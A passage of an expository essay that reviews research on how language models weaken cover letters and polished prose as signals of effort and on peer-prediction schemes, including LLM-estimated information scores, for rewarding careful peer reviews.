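Before language models, a better letter was worth a good deal to an applicant, whose average bid was 149 dollars. When Galdin and Silbert separated questions about tailoring from questions about general quality, they found that employers paid for tailoring but paid no significant premium for general quality. A freelancer can send the same flawless letter to a hundred employers, so good grammar is little evidence of her interest in any particular job.

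The last two rows of the table show why the premium fell. The time that freelancers spent on an application still predicted how well they did the job, but the letter no longer revealed that time. Letters from the platform's tool scored 11.9 on average, and those that took longer scored slightly lower. Letter scores varied more than before, but the differences no longer helped employers predict who would do good work.

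These are before-and-after comparisons, and other things changed too. For instance, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. Ratings also exist only for the people employers hired. But the timing supports the researchers' explanation. The premium began to fall soon after ChatGPT appeared, and letter scores jumped in the month when the platform introduced its tool, even when the researchers compared each freelancer only with herself. The later sample of completed jobs is smaller (1,659 against 8,185), but the decline in the letters' predictive value is probably too large to be due to chance.

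### Who gets the job without the signal

The paper's best-known figures come from a simulation. Galdin and Silbert fitted a version of Spence's model to the data from before ChatGPT, then calculated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from letters and everything else stayed the same. In this simulated market, employers hire freelancers from the most able fifth 19 per cent less often and those from the least able fifth 14 per cent more often.

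Able freelancers lose partly because they tend to charge more. In the model, a freelancer's ability has a correlation of 0.19 with the cost of doing the job. Without informative letters, employers rely more on price, which favours cheaper and often less able people. The most able fifth lose 24 per cent of their hires if they are also among the most expensive, but only 15 per cent if they are among the cheapest. Reputation is a poor substitute for the letter, because reputation, country and arrival time together explain only about 3 per cent of the estimated variation in ability.

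The effect on welfare is much smaller. Average wages fall by 5 per cent, which roughly offsets the loss of ability for employers and leaves them very slightly better off. The freelancers' total gain from the market falls by 4 per cent.

The model estimates freelancers' ability, which nobody observed directly, from the prices they asked and the time they spent on their applications. It assumes that abler people find it easier to write a careful application, so a slow but competent programmer who disliked writing letters would count as less able. The simulation also removes the letter's value entirely, whereas in 2024 employers still paid more than half the old premium. The 19 and 14 per cent are therefore estimates of what would happen if the signal collapsed completely, not measurements of what had happened by 2024.

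### Complex prose in manuscripts

In scientific papers, too, fluent writing seems to have stopped being a sign of effort. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from three archives, dated January 2018 to June 2024. To identify those written with an LLM's help, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite older abstracts, compared its choice of words with the originals, and looked for the same traces in new abstracts. They measured the complexity of the writing with the Flesch formula, which combines sentence length with syllables per word. As a proxy for quality, they checked whether a preprint from 2023 or later had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

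Among papers without signs of LLM use, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published. Papers with such signs had more complex prose on average, but within this group greater complexity was associated with a lower chance of publication. The pattern held in all three archives and for other measures, such as promotional language. It also appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations. The scores are an important check because many good preprints from 2024 would not have had time to appear in a journal by June.

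Spence's model can explain why complex prose stops indicating quality, but not why it starts to indicate poor quality. If everyone can produce it without effort, it should have no relation to quality. Perhaps authors with weak results leave more of the writing to a language model. Reviewers may also recognise machine-written prose and mark it down. Because the study measures quality by the reviewers' decisions, a lower score would then partly reflect their dislike of the style.

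Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex LLM prose often disguises weak research. If so, it did not fool reviewers very well, since they were less likely to accept these papers. The larger problem may be the time it takes to identify the weak research. Authors who began to use LLMs then posted between 36 and 60 per cent more papers than similar authors who did not, depending on the archive. Editors therefore have more papers to sort, and can no longer use the quality of the writing as a shortcut. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely on the authors' reputation and institution instead.

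The study does not establish that LLMs caused these changes. Authors who use LLMs may differ from those who do not. The detection method also misses people who heavily edit the model's text, so the group without signs of LLM use probably includes some of the most careful users.

### Capable people who write poorly

An obvious objection is that polished prose was never a fair test, because a good programmer or biologist may write poor English. A language model lets employers and editors judge such people by their work instead of their English.

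We can extend the earlier example to include such people. Suppose that of 100 applicants, 40 are able and write easily, 10 are able but struggle with English, and 50 are weak. A tailored letter costs each of the ten who struggle with English 9 dollars, so they don't send one when everyone writes their own. Employers then see 40 tailored letters, all from able applicants, and 60 applicants without one, of whom one in six is able. Once a model writes everyone's letter, all 100 applicants look the same to employers, and half of them are able.

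- The ten strugglers' apparent chance of being able rises from 17 to 50 per cent, which is less than they deserve but much better than before.
- The 50 weak applicants gain just as much, and they don't deserve it.
- The 40 able writers fall from 100 to 50 per cent.

An employer who chooses at random among the tailored letters used to get an able person every time and now does so half the time. If the effort of writing a letter depended only on the applicant's English, not on ability, the letter would have been useless to the employer from the start, and making it effortless would remove an unfair barrier without making the employer's choice any worse. The economist Bo Cowgill likewise argues that the effect depends on conditions, and that easier writing can even reveal skill more clearly, according to Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a podcast episode about his work.

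The data support part of the objection. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, also studied Freelancer.com and found that access to the platform's letter-writing tool made letters more tailored and brought more callbacks. Letters improved most among people who had previously written poorly. But only a minority of applications used the tool, so some of the benefit may have come from standing out against letters written without it, an advantage that shrinks as more people use such tools. The study also grouped people by how well they wrote, so it does not show how many of the poor writers were good programmers.

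*Labor market signals* (2026, forthcoming in the *Journal of Labor Economics*) is less encouraging. It reports that LLMs particularly improved the letters of lower-quality applicants, yet these applicants received no more invitations to interview. Most of the improvements were in standardised passages that recruiters cared little about. When recruiters learned that applicants were using LLMs, they valued good letters written by people more highly. This fits what Galdin and Silbert found about general polish. If employers were already paying little attention to grammar and tone, better grammar could not help a capable applicant much, though a model could still save her time when tailoring a letter in a second language.

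Among scientists, output rose most for those who probably had the most trouble with English. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43 to 89 per cent more papers after they began to use LLMs, compared with 24 to 46 per cent for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Kusumegi and colleagues inferred language background from names and institutions, which is a rough guide. The figures are good evidence that LLMs lower a barrier to writing papers, but they only count papers and don't measure how many good ones the barrier had prevented.

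Galdin and Silbert suggest that employers could rely less on applications and hire people for short trial periods. Because a trial tests a programmer's code, it would be fairer to a good programmer with weak English, and a weak programmer could not pass it with a good letter. But a trial costs much more than reading a letter, on a platform where the average completed job pays $334.

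## Reviews scored by how well they predict another review

An editor cannot test a review the way an employer can test a programmer's code by running it, but she usually asks several people to review the same paper, so she can use each review to score the others. *Peer prediction* pays a reviewer according to how well her report helps to predict another reviewer's report on the same item. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, with online ratings and academic reviews in mind.

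They wanted to solve two problems. Forming an opinion takes time and mostly helps other people, and raters may hold back an honest opinion to be kind or to avoid retaliation. At Slashdot, a news site where users earned points for rating comments, staff noticed that some people entered ratings faster than anyone could have read the comments.

### Why paying for agreement fails

The obvious scheme is to pay two raters when they agree, but this can reward dishonest reviews. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated eBay seller will still expect the next buyer to be satisfied. If she is paid for agreeing with him, she will withhold her complaint.

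Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product gives 85 per cent of raters a good experience, and a bad one 45 per cent. A rater who has a bad experience thinks the product is probably bad, but she still puts the chance that the next rater has a good experience at 54 per cent. So if she wants a reward for agreement, she will report a good experience.

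Peer prediction pays for an accurate forecast instead. An organiser uses the rater's report to calculate how likely her peer is to report a good experience, then pays her by a proper scoring rule once the peer's report arrives. Suppose she had a bad experience. If she reports it, the organiser's forecast is 54 per cent, which matches her own belief. If she claims a good experience, the forecast is 71 per cent, which she knows is too high. (The 2004 version of the paper prints 51 at one point, but its next calculation uses 71.) Under the logarithmic scoring rule, using natural logarithms, her expected score is −0.69 for the honest report and about −0.75 for the false one.

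The general proof has the same structure.

1. Assume that the peer reports honestly, so that his report reveals his signal.
2. Different signals lead the rater to different beliefs about her peer's report. This condition, *stochastic relevance*, fails only by coincidence.
3. An honest report makes the organiser's forecast equal to her belief, and any other report makes it different.
4. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, only the honest report gives her the highest expected payment.

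Honesty is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only her own behaviour. The rater doesn't have to calculate anything, but she must trust the organiser's calculations. The organiser must know how often good and bad products satisfy people.

To make raters try the product, the organiser multiplies all scores by a constant. In the example, a rater who reports a good experience without trying the product expects a score of −0.66, and one who tries it and reports honestly expects −0.63. The unrounded difference is 0.024 points. If trying the product takes one dollar's worth of effort, the organiser must pay more than about 41 dollars per point. At that rate, the rater's best and worst possible payments are 37 dollars apart. The organiser can add a fixed sum so that nobody ends up owing money, without changing the incentives.

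### Equilibria in which nobody does the work

The proof assumes an honest peer. Suppose all raters report a good experience without trying the product. A rater who does the same scores −0.34 every time, while one who reports a bad experience scores −0.62, so nobody gains by switching. Raters also score higher this way than under honest reporting, which averages −0.63 and takes effort. Everyone reporting a bad experience is another equilibrium, though the score is only −0.77.

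Later schemes compare reports on several items so that raters gain nothing by giving everything the same rating. One, published by Shnayder and colleagues in 2016, gives a point when two raters agree on an item and subtracts the probability that they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each rating on other items. If everyone rates everything as good, that probability is 100%, so they score zero. Such schemes also do not require the organiser to know in advance how often good products satisfy people.

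Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) objected in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that these schemes assume each rater learns only one thing about an item. Students who grade each other's essays can see the length, formatting and number of grammatical errors at a glance, and a critic can describe a restaurant's decor without eating there. Each of these is a *cheap signal*, which raters can agree on without doing the work of evaluating the item.

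Suppose a batch of papers is split evenly among four topics, and each abstract states its paper's topic. Half the papers on each topic have a flaw that only careful readers notice. The editor asks reviewers for a rating from 1 to 4 and scores the ratings with the scheme that deducts chance agreement.

- If reviewers read carefully, they give flawed papers 1 and sound papers 4. They always agree, and chance would produce agreement half the time, so each earns 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 points per paper.
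- If they use the rating as a code for the topic, they also always agree. But chance would now produce agreement only a quarter of the time, so each earns 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 points.

The code pays better and takes a minute, and it tells the editor nothing about flaws.

Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this for *universal* schemes, which work for any group of at least three raters and without advance knowledge of how their signals are distributed. They show that, for every such scheme, honest reporting is not the best equilibrium for everybody in some situations. If careful reading takes effort, there are also situations in which every rater would be better off in an equilibrium based on a signal that takes less effort to obtain. To prove this stronger result, they suppose that the careful signal and the easier one follow the same statistical pattern. A scheme that uses only the reports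 must then pay the same for both, so raters are better off using the easier signal because it saves them effort.

The theorems show that such situations exist, but not that they are common. Raters also have to settle on the same low-effort signal. Students might do so without discussion if they all mark down bad grammar, but reviewers would probably have to agree on a numbering of topics beforehand. In three experiments that Gao and colleagues cite, people reported truthfully, and in another they colluded on uninformative reports.

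The theorems do not cover the original method, in which the organiser knows the distribution of signals. But the product example shows that honesty isn't always the best-paid equilibrium under that method either.

### Checking some of the reports

Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler solution for an editor who has a few trusted readers. The editor compares a random share of the reports with a trusted reader's report, pays for agreement on those, and pays a flat fee for the rest. Two of the three researchers had used such a system for peer grading in a large class over three years, and they report that it worked well.

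Suppose the editor pays 200 dollars per point and a careful reading takes a reviewer time worth 40 dollars. When a trusted reader checks a paper, a careful reviewer earns 100 dollars, while one who used the topic code earns nothing on average, because the code matches the trusted rating only by chance. Careful reading therefore pays if the editor checks at least 40 per cent of the papers, whatever the other reviewers do.

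One might expect the editor to need fewer checks if she used peer prediction for the unchecked papers instead of a flat fee, but she would need more. If the other reviewers use the code, a reviewer who reads carefully gives up 150 dollars on every unchecked paper. She gains by reading only if

100p − 150(1 − p) > 40,

where p is the share of papers that the editor checks, so p must exceed 76 per cent. With p above 60 per cent, all reviewers would be better off if everyone were honest, but none of them would want to change alone until it reached 76. Gao and colleagues prove that the flat fee never needs more checks than a large class of peer-prediction schemes needs to make honesty the best equilibrium for everyone. The class includes all the universal schemes they knew of, under some conditions on the scoring rules and the cheap signal.

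Checking 40 per cent of papers still means having many of them reviewed twice. An editor who paid 1,000 dollars per point would need to check only 8 per cent, but a careful reviewer would then earn 500 dollars for each checked paper. Gao and colleagues count the checks as a cost but not the rewards, because they have grades and points in mind rather than money.

### What remains after discounting the abstract

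A written review has room for both the topic and the flaw, which changes the comparison. Score it in bits, by how much it improves the prediction of the other review:

log₂ [ P(peer's review | own review) / P(peer's review) ].

A careful peer mentions one of four topics and says whether the paper has a flaw, so there are eight equally likely reviews.

- An empty review leaves the probability of the peer's actual review at 1/8 and earns log₂ 1 = 0 bits.
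- A review based on the abstract gives the topic and raises the probability to 1/2. It earns log₂ 4 = 2 bits.
- A careful review raises it to 1 and earns log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

Two thirds of the careful reviewer's score thus comes from information the editor already had. To discount it, the editor calculates both probabilities given the abstract. The peer's review then starts with a probability of 1/2. An empty review or one based only on the abstract doesn't raise this probability, so it earns 0 bits, while a careful review earns 1 bit.

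The table also shows what happens when the peer reads only the abstract and the editor's predictions take this into account.

| Own review | Careful peer | Careful peer, abstract discounted | Peer who read only the abstract | Same peer, abstract discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Based on the abstract | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Careful | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If both reviewers use only the abstract, each earns 2 bits without the discount. If one of them read the paper and reported the flaw, she would still earn 2, because reporting it would not help to predict a review that never mentions flaws. With the discount, both earn nothing, and she would still gain nothing by reading the paper.

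Skimming therefore earns nothing once the abstract is discounted, but two reviewers who both skim are still in equilibrium. At 60 dollars per bit, with careful reading again costing 40, a reviewer gains 20 dollars by reading if her peer reads and loses 40 if he does not. With or without the discount, she will read only if she thinks the chance that he does is above two thirds. The discount does reduce what the editor pays each reviewer, from 120 dollars to nothing if both skim and from 180 to 60 dollars if both read carefully.

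*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) used this idea before language models could do the calculation. According to Lu and colleagues, the scheme asks each person for both a low-effort signal and a considered answer, then discounts the low-effort signal. In peer review, the editor doesn't need to ask for that signal because the abstract, which the editor already has, serves as one.

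### A language model as the forecaster

The remaining difficulty is the forecast itself. For a product with two possible ratings, the organiser needs only a few probabilities. For written reviews, he would need the probability of every possible review given every other, and no journal has enough past reviews to estimate that. Lu and colleagues take these probabilities from a language model, which is trained to predict text. They propose two scores, the Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism (GPPM) and the Generative Synopsis Peer Prediction Mechanism (GSPPM):

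GPPM = log P_LLM(peer's review | own review)

GSPPM = log P_LLM(peer's review | own review, synopsis)

For conference papers, the synopsis is the abstract. Unlike the scores in bits above, these formulas do not subtract the log-probability that the peer's review had beforehand. Leaving it out doesn't affect a reviewer's incentives because she cannot influence it.

The theory requires that, for every signal a careful reviewer might have, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of her peer's review and the model's predicted probabilities is at most ε (ε′ when the model also has the synopsis). If this holds and the peer reads carefully and reports honestly, a careful and honest reviewer has at least the following lead in expected score. In the table, X is what she learns from careful reading, Y is what her peer learns, L is what skimming would have shown her, and Θ is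 the synopsis.

| Alternative behaviour | Lead under GPPM | Lead under GSPPM | Leads in the example, without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reading, false report | −ε | −ε′ | 0 and 0 |
| Skimming | I(X; Y given L) − ε | I(X; Y given L and Θ) − ε′ | 1 and 1 bit |
| No effort | I(X; Y) − ε | I(X; Y given Θ) − ε′ | 3 and 1 bits |

Here I(X; Y given L) is the mutual information that remains between the two readers' signals once L is known. The example's values follow from the topics and the flaw. Careful reading outscores skimming by the same amount under GSPPM as under GPPM, but its lead over no effort is smaller. Lu and colleagues say the practical advantages of GSPPM are that skimmers cannot collect partial payment and that the score contains less noise from shared superficial content.

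The editor turns the scores into money by paying α dollars per bit. Under GPPM, Lu and colleagues set α to the larger of

(c_h − c_l) / I(X; Y given L) and c_h / I(X; Y),

where c_h is the cost of careful reading and c_l the cost of skimming. If reading costs 40 dollars and skimming nothing, this gives 40 dollars per bit in the example, and the corresponding formula for GSPPM gives the same. Nobody can then gain more than αε by deviating. With an error of 0.1 bits, that is at most 4 dollars.

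Lu and colleagues call their assumption strong, and it is hard to test because nobody knows the true probability of a review. Errors also add up over a text, so an average error of 0.01 bits per token would total 2 bits over 200 tokens, more than the whole reward for finding the flaw.

The guarantee again holds only for a reviewer whose peer is careful and honest. The score is a sum of log-probabilities, which are never above zero, so it tends to be higher when the peer's review is short and predictable. Two reviewers could therefore raise each other's scores by agreeing to write three bland lines each. Lu and colleagues leave malicious strategies for later research.

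### Stripping the style

To calculate a score, Lu and colleagues told Llama-2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, that it was the second reviewer of a paper and showed it the first review. They then added up the log-probabilities that the model gave to each token in turn of the second reviewer's actual review.

This method also rewards shared habits when it is used on raw reviews. For example, most reviewers start by summarising the paper, so one summary helps to predict another. Lu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 rewrite every conference review as a list of short judgments, each beginning with "The reviewer appreciates", "criticizes", "questions" or "suggests". A review of the symmetric functions paper from the opening example became seven such lines, including one in which the reviewer questions a step in the proof of Lemma 4.

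The rewriting removes padding and polish, but it can also remove substance, because GPT-4 is instructed to leave out details such as the paper's methods and findings. The line about Lemma 4 kept some detail anyway, but a criticism made up entirely of such detail could be reduced to "questions the method", which would apply to many papers. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and suggest adapting the rewriting step to each task.

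They also tried a cruder version for models whose probabilities are unavailable. GPT-4 rates from −3 to 3 how strongly the first review supports or contradicts each judgment in the second, and the score is the sum of these ratings. In their example, one reviewer asks why the error in Figure 5 does not fall and wants figures moved into the main paper. GPT-4 rates this as strong support for the other reviewer's complaint that the plots are hard to read, although the two reviewers could easily have meant different problems.

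### Tests on conference and restaurant reviews

Lu and colleagues tested the scores on 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to the 2020 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), and on 198,444 Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants. They drew two reviews of the same item, scored one against the other, made the scored review worse, and scored it again. They did this 500 times for ICLR and 1,000 times for Yelp.

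The table gives the results for GPPM with rewriting. Lu and colleagues found that the changes in score were roughly normally distributed. The chance that the original outscores the damaged version in a single comparison is therefore about Φ(mean / standard deviation), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Damage to the review | Mean drop, ICLR (standard deviation) | Ranked correctly | Mean drop, Yelp (standard deviation) | Ranked correctly |
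|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced by a review of another item | 20.8 (20.5) | 84% | 5.0 (10.9) | 68% |
| Every other sentence deleted | 5.1 (15.3) | 63% | 0.5 (7.3) | 53% |
| Every other judgment deleted | 8.9 (10.5) | 80% | 0.4 (5.6) | 53% |

All six mean drops are statistically significant. The score clearly falls when conference reviews lose content, but it barely changes when half the text of restaurant reviews is deleted, perhaps because these reviews are short and varied and one customer's meal is a poor guide to another's. The text carried more information than the numerical ratings. When Lu and colleagues scored ICLR reviewers by their ratings alone, swapping in a rating from another paper lowered the score by 0.34 standard deviations, compared with 1.01 when they scored the text.

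In a harder test, they replaced the human review with one that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote after receiving the paper. GSPPM could discount the abstract here, but the Yelp data had no suitable synopsis to discount.

| Replacement | Rewriting step | GPPM: mean drop (standard deviation) | Human ranked higher | GSPPM: mean drop (standard deviation) | Human ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 10.0 (19.3) | 70% | 9.2 (14.2) | 74% |
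| GPT-4 | Yes | 2.9 (20.5) | 56% | 5.4 (14.7) | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 8.1 (31.9) | 60% | 13.8 (23.7) | 72% |
| GPT-4 | No | −0.5 (31.7) | 49% | 12.9 (23.6) | 71% |

Without the rewriting step, GPPM scores did not distinguish GPT-4's reviews from human ones. With it, GPT-4's reviews scored significantly lower, by 2.9 on average, and discounting the abstract made the difference clearer. GPT-4's reviews also scored higher than GPT-3.5's on both measures, as Lu and colleagues had expected.

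GSPPM ranks the human review above GPT-4's in 71 per cent of cases without rewriting, compared with 64 per cent with it. But without rewriting, it also penalises the two models almost equally. Lu and colleagues suspect that it was responding to a writing style that the models share and human reviewers do not. If so, a reviewer could recover much of the lost score by asking the model to write more like a person, and the 64 per cent figure is more trustworthy.

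Sixty-four per cent is not much better than tossing a coin. If the errors are independent, an editor would have to average GSPPM scores over about 21 reviews from each person, or GPPM scores over about 135, to have a 95 per cent chance of ranking a careful reviewer above someone who submits GPT-4's reviews. Few people review that many papers for one conference. The ICLR papers had three reviews on average, so she could compare each review with two others instead of one, but this would remove only part of the noise.

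Ranking reviewers of different papers would be harder still, because a reviewer's score also depends on how predictable the peer review is. This didn't affect the comparison in the experiment, where the human review and its replacement were scored against the same peer review.

Lu and colleagues point out that incentives need only a difference in the average score, which is true for reviewers who don't mind risk. GSPPM would have to pay about 7.50 dollars per point to make up for 40 dollars' worth of reading. The difference in pay between a human review and GPT-4's would then average 40 dollars, with a standard deviation of 110 dollars. Under GPPM the standard deviation would be about 280 dollars. With pay this variable, a cautious reviewer might well choose to skip the reading.

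### Whether the human review is the better one

Lu and colleagues count a lower score for GPT-4 as a success in these tests because they assume human experts write better reviews. The evidence they cite for this is from 2023 and is mixed. Models could verify authors' checklists, but they did poorly at picking out clearly better papers and sometimes invented details when asked for specific improvements. Yet in a survey reported in *Can Large Language Models Provide Useful Feedback on Research Papers?* (2023), more than half the participants appreciated GPT-4's feedback, and over 80 per cent found it more useful than feedback from at least some human reviewers.

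GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so the survey probably understates what current models can do. The experiment also cannot show whether GPT-4's reviews contained less information about the papers or just different information, because every peer was human. If a model finds a real error that human reviewers overlook, reporting it will not help the model's review predict theirs and may lower its score. A fairer test would use recent papers with known errors, like the flawed manuscript that medical editors once sent to their reviewers, and count the errors each reviewer finds.

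Lu and colleagues chose reviews from 2020 because machine-written ones were rare then. An editor can no longer assume they are rare. ICML's rejections in 2026 showed that some reviewers use models even when their own papers may be rejected for it, but did not show how good their reviews were.

If both reviewers submit a model's review, they share a signal that the abstract does not contain and that they can get without reading the paper. Suppose the model gives both reviewers the same answer about whether the paper has a flaw, and is right 75 per cent of the time. Their reviews predict each other perfectly and earn 1 bit each, even with the abstract discounted. Two careful readers would also earn 1 bit each. At 60 dollars per bit, the careful readers would keep 20 dollars each after the cost of reading, and the reviewers who used the model would keep 60 dollars each.

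Honesty remains an equilibrium in this example, because a copied answer earns only 0.19 bits against a careful peer. But both reviewers would prefer the other equilibrium, as in the theorem by Gao and colleagues.

An editor could generate a machine review herself and discount it along with the abstract. Copying the model's answer would then earn nothing, and she would pay careful readers only for what the model missed. If the model is right 75 per cent of the time, that is 0.81 bits, so she would have to pay at least 49 dollars per bit to cover 40 dollars' worth of reading. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, only 0.29 bits remain, and the price rises to about 140 dollars per bit. She would also have to guess which model the reviewers are using.

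## Information scores tested against padding and rewording

A language model still has to estimate how much a review reveals about a peer's review, regardless of what an editor discounts. Three studies published between 2024 and 2026 tested whether padding and rewording could distort the estimate.

### Why rewriting adds no information

Let X be a review, Y a peer's review of the same paper, and X′ a version of X that the writer has cut, padded or reworded without going back to the paper. The *data-processing inequality* states that

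I(X′; Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

The proof takes the information that X and X′ together share with Y and splits it in two ways:

I(X, X′; Y) = I(X; Y) + I(X′; Y given X)

I(X, X′; Y) = I(X′; Y) + I(X; Y given X′)

The last term in the upper line is zero because the writer made X′ from X alone, so anyone who has X learns nothing more about Y from X′. The last term in the lower line cannot be negative, so I(X′; Y) is at most I(X; Y). The two are equal if a reader can recover X from X′, for example by crossing out the filler.

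The inequality does not apply when a writer takes more material from the paper. The padded reviews at NeurIPS contained the papers' abstracts, and copying an abstract adds information about the paper. If a short review never mentioned the topic, adding the abstract could make it share more information with a peer's review, unless the score discounts the abstract.

The inequality also does not rule out lying. If a reviewer always reported the opposite of her verdict on whether a paper was sound, her reviews would share as much information with a peer's as honest ones would, because anyone who knew her habit could recover her real verdicts. A language model that takes words in their ordinary sense will probably score such reviews lower, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

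### How far an estimate can be fooled

Suppose that a model's estimate is never more than ε away from the true mutual information, whatever the writer does to her text. Xu and colleagues (2026) show how much she could then gain:

estimate for X′ ≤ I(X′; Y) + ε ≤ I(X; Y) + ε ≤ estimate for X + 2ε.

If a review and its padded version both share 1 bit with the peer's review, and ε is 0.3, the original might score 0.7 and the padded version 1.3. The assumption is strong because the estimate must be accurate for every manipulated text as well as for ordinary reviews, and a writer looking for a weakness would try the odd texts on which a model is most likely to be wrong.

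### GEM and GEM-S

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, estimate mutual information with a score called GEM (Generative Estimator for Mutual Information):

GEM = log P(peer's review | own review) − log P(peer's review).

The first term is the GPPM score. The second is the score the model gives the peer's review when the prompt marks the reviewer's own review as "Not Available". Subtracting the second term removes the advantage of having a predictable peer, which makes it fairer to compare reviewers of different papers. GEM-S also adds the abstract to the prompt in both terms, which discounts information the abstract already contains. Llama-3.1, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, supplied the probabilities. Before scoring, GPT-4o turned both reviews into bare lists of judgments, as in the experiments by Lu and colleagues.

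To compare GEM with human ratings, the researchers used about 180 student reviews of 30 project proposals. The instructor had graded each review A, B or C. The rank correlation with these grades was 0.43 for GEM, 0.48 for GEM-S and 0.54 for GPT-4o used as a judge. Without the rewriting step, GEM's correlation fell to 0.30.

The researchers then altered human reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2023. To pad the reviews, they put the same empty introduction at the start of each section in every review, along with a one-sentence summary of the review's own points. To reword them, they asked a model to make each review more fluent without changing its content. They also tried three changes that should lower the score. The table gives the change in average score, in standard deviations.

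| Change to the review | GPT-4o judge | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Reworded by GPT-4o | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Reworded by Llama-3.1 | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Every other sentence deleted | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Deleted sentences replaced with filler | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Replaced by a review written from the abstract | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |

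All three manipulations raised the judge's scores by a small but significant amount, and none raised GEM or GEM-S. By comparison, padding at NeurIPS raised human ratings by roughly 0.4 standard deviations of a single rating, about four times the effect of padding on GPT-4o's scores, though the NeurIPS padding was also much longer. The last row is more worrying for users of LLM judges, because the judge had the full paper in its prompt and still scored reviews higher when they came from a model that had only the abstract.

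On 300 restaurants from Yelp, rewording raised the judge's scores by 0.30 and 0.45 standard deviations and left GEM almost unchanged.

### How much the rewriting step contributes

GPT-4o had removed most of the padding before GEM scored the text, so the results may depend as much on this cleaning as on the formula. A further test in the same paper suggests they do. When a Llama model did the cleaning instead, padding raised GEM by 0.14 standard deviations and GEM-S by 0.11, about as much as it had raised the judge's scores. Llama's rewording raised GEM by 0.12 and GEM-S by 0.16. GEM's correlation with the instructor's grades also fell, to 0.27.

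Xu and colleagues (2024) expect cleaning to improve as models improve. That seems likely, but better cleaning would help an LLM judge too, and the paper does not test a judge on cleaned reviews. Its figures for GEM without cleaning cannot resolve this either, because the same three values appear under both the deletions and the manipulations, which looks like a copying error.

On average, rewording a review can raise its GEM score only by reducing the effect of the model's errors. Rewording can change only the first term of GEM, because the second does not depend on the writer's review. Since the logarithmic score is proper, errors in the model's probabilities can only lower the expected value of the first term. Rewording therefore cannot raise that term, on average, above what a perfect model would have given the original. If the model partly misreads a muddled review, and this lowers the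 first term by 0.4 bits on average, a tidier version could recover up to 0.4 bits without adding any information.

### Asking whether two texts have the same source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, use a different measure of shared information. It is based on *total variation distance*, which for two probability distributions P and Q is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|.

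*Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) defines the total variation distance between two distributions, P and Q, as the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Robertson and Koyejo take P to be the distribution of pairs of reports on the same item, and Q that of pairs on different items. If the distance is zero, two reports on the same item have no more in common than two reports on different items.

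To estimate the distance, a language model judges whether two reports "show evidence of coming from the same task/source". The score is the share of matched pairs the model accepts minus the share of mismatched pairs it accepts. On average, the score cannot exceed the true distance, and it equals that distance if the model judges the pairs as well as possible. Suppose two careful readers always agree on whether a paper has an error, and half the papers in the batch have one. A model that accepts every pair with the same verdict accepts all the matched pairs and half the mismatched ones, so the score is 0.5. The two readers' verdicts share 1 bit of information.

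### Why a bounded score should be harder to game

A logarithmic score has no upper limit, so one odd detail that two reviews share can outweigh everything else. Suppose two reviews of the same paper both contain a six-character code of digits and the letters a to f. There are about 16.8 million such codes. A model given one review could predict the code in the other, which would add up to 24 bits to the score. Finding the flaw in the earlier example added only one bit. The total-variation score cannot exceed 1, so a review that already scored 0.75 could gain at most 0.25 from the code.

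Robertson and Koyejo also prove a limit on how much information anyone can certify from N pairs of reports without knowing how the reports are distributed. The proof covers methods that use only which reports recur. With 100 pairs, and a 5 per cent failure rate on top of any error the method already allows, the limit for mutual information is 18.6 bits. Each further bit takes 41 per cent more pairs, so ten more bits take 32 times as many. For total variation, the limit with 100 pairs is already within a few millionths of the maximum of 1. A language model reads the reports instead of just counting repeats, so the theorem gives a reason to prefer the bounded score, total variation, but doesn't guarantee that it works.

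The upper limit leaves little room to reward a reviewer for reading closely. In the earlier example, half the papers have a flaw, and each paper is on one of several equally common topics. The peer reads carefully, and the unrelated reviews come from the whole batch.

| Number of topics | Review based on the abstract | Careful review | Difference | Difference in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 1 |
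| 100 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 1 |

When papers cover many topics, two reviews that name the same topic are almost certainly about the same paper, so naming the topic earns nearly full marks. An editor could avoid this by taking the unrelated reviews from other papers on the same topic. The review based on the abstract would then earn 0 and the careful one 0.5.

### Results against GPPM and LLM judges

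To test the score, Robertson and Koyejo had GPT-4o-mini translate, summarise and review texts under about 30 instructions. Some asked for faithful work, some only for a different style, and others for distortion or minimal effort. The same model then answered the "same source" question and also judged which of two texts was better, with or without the source in its prompt.

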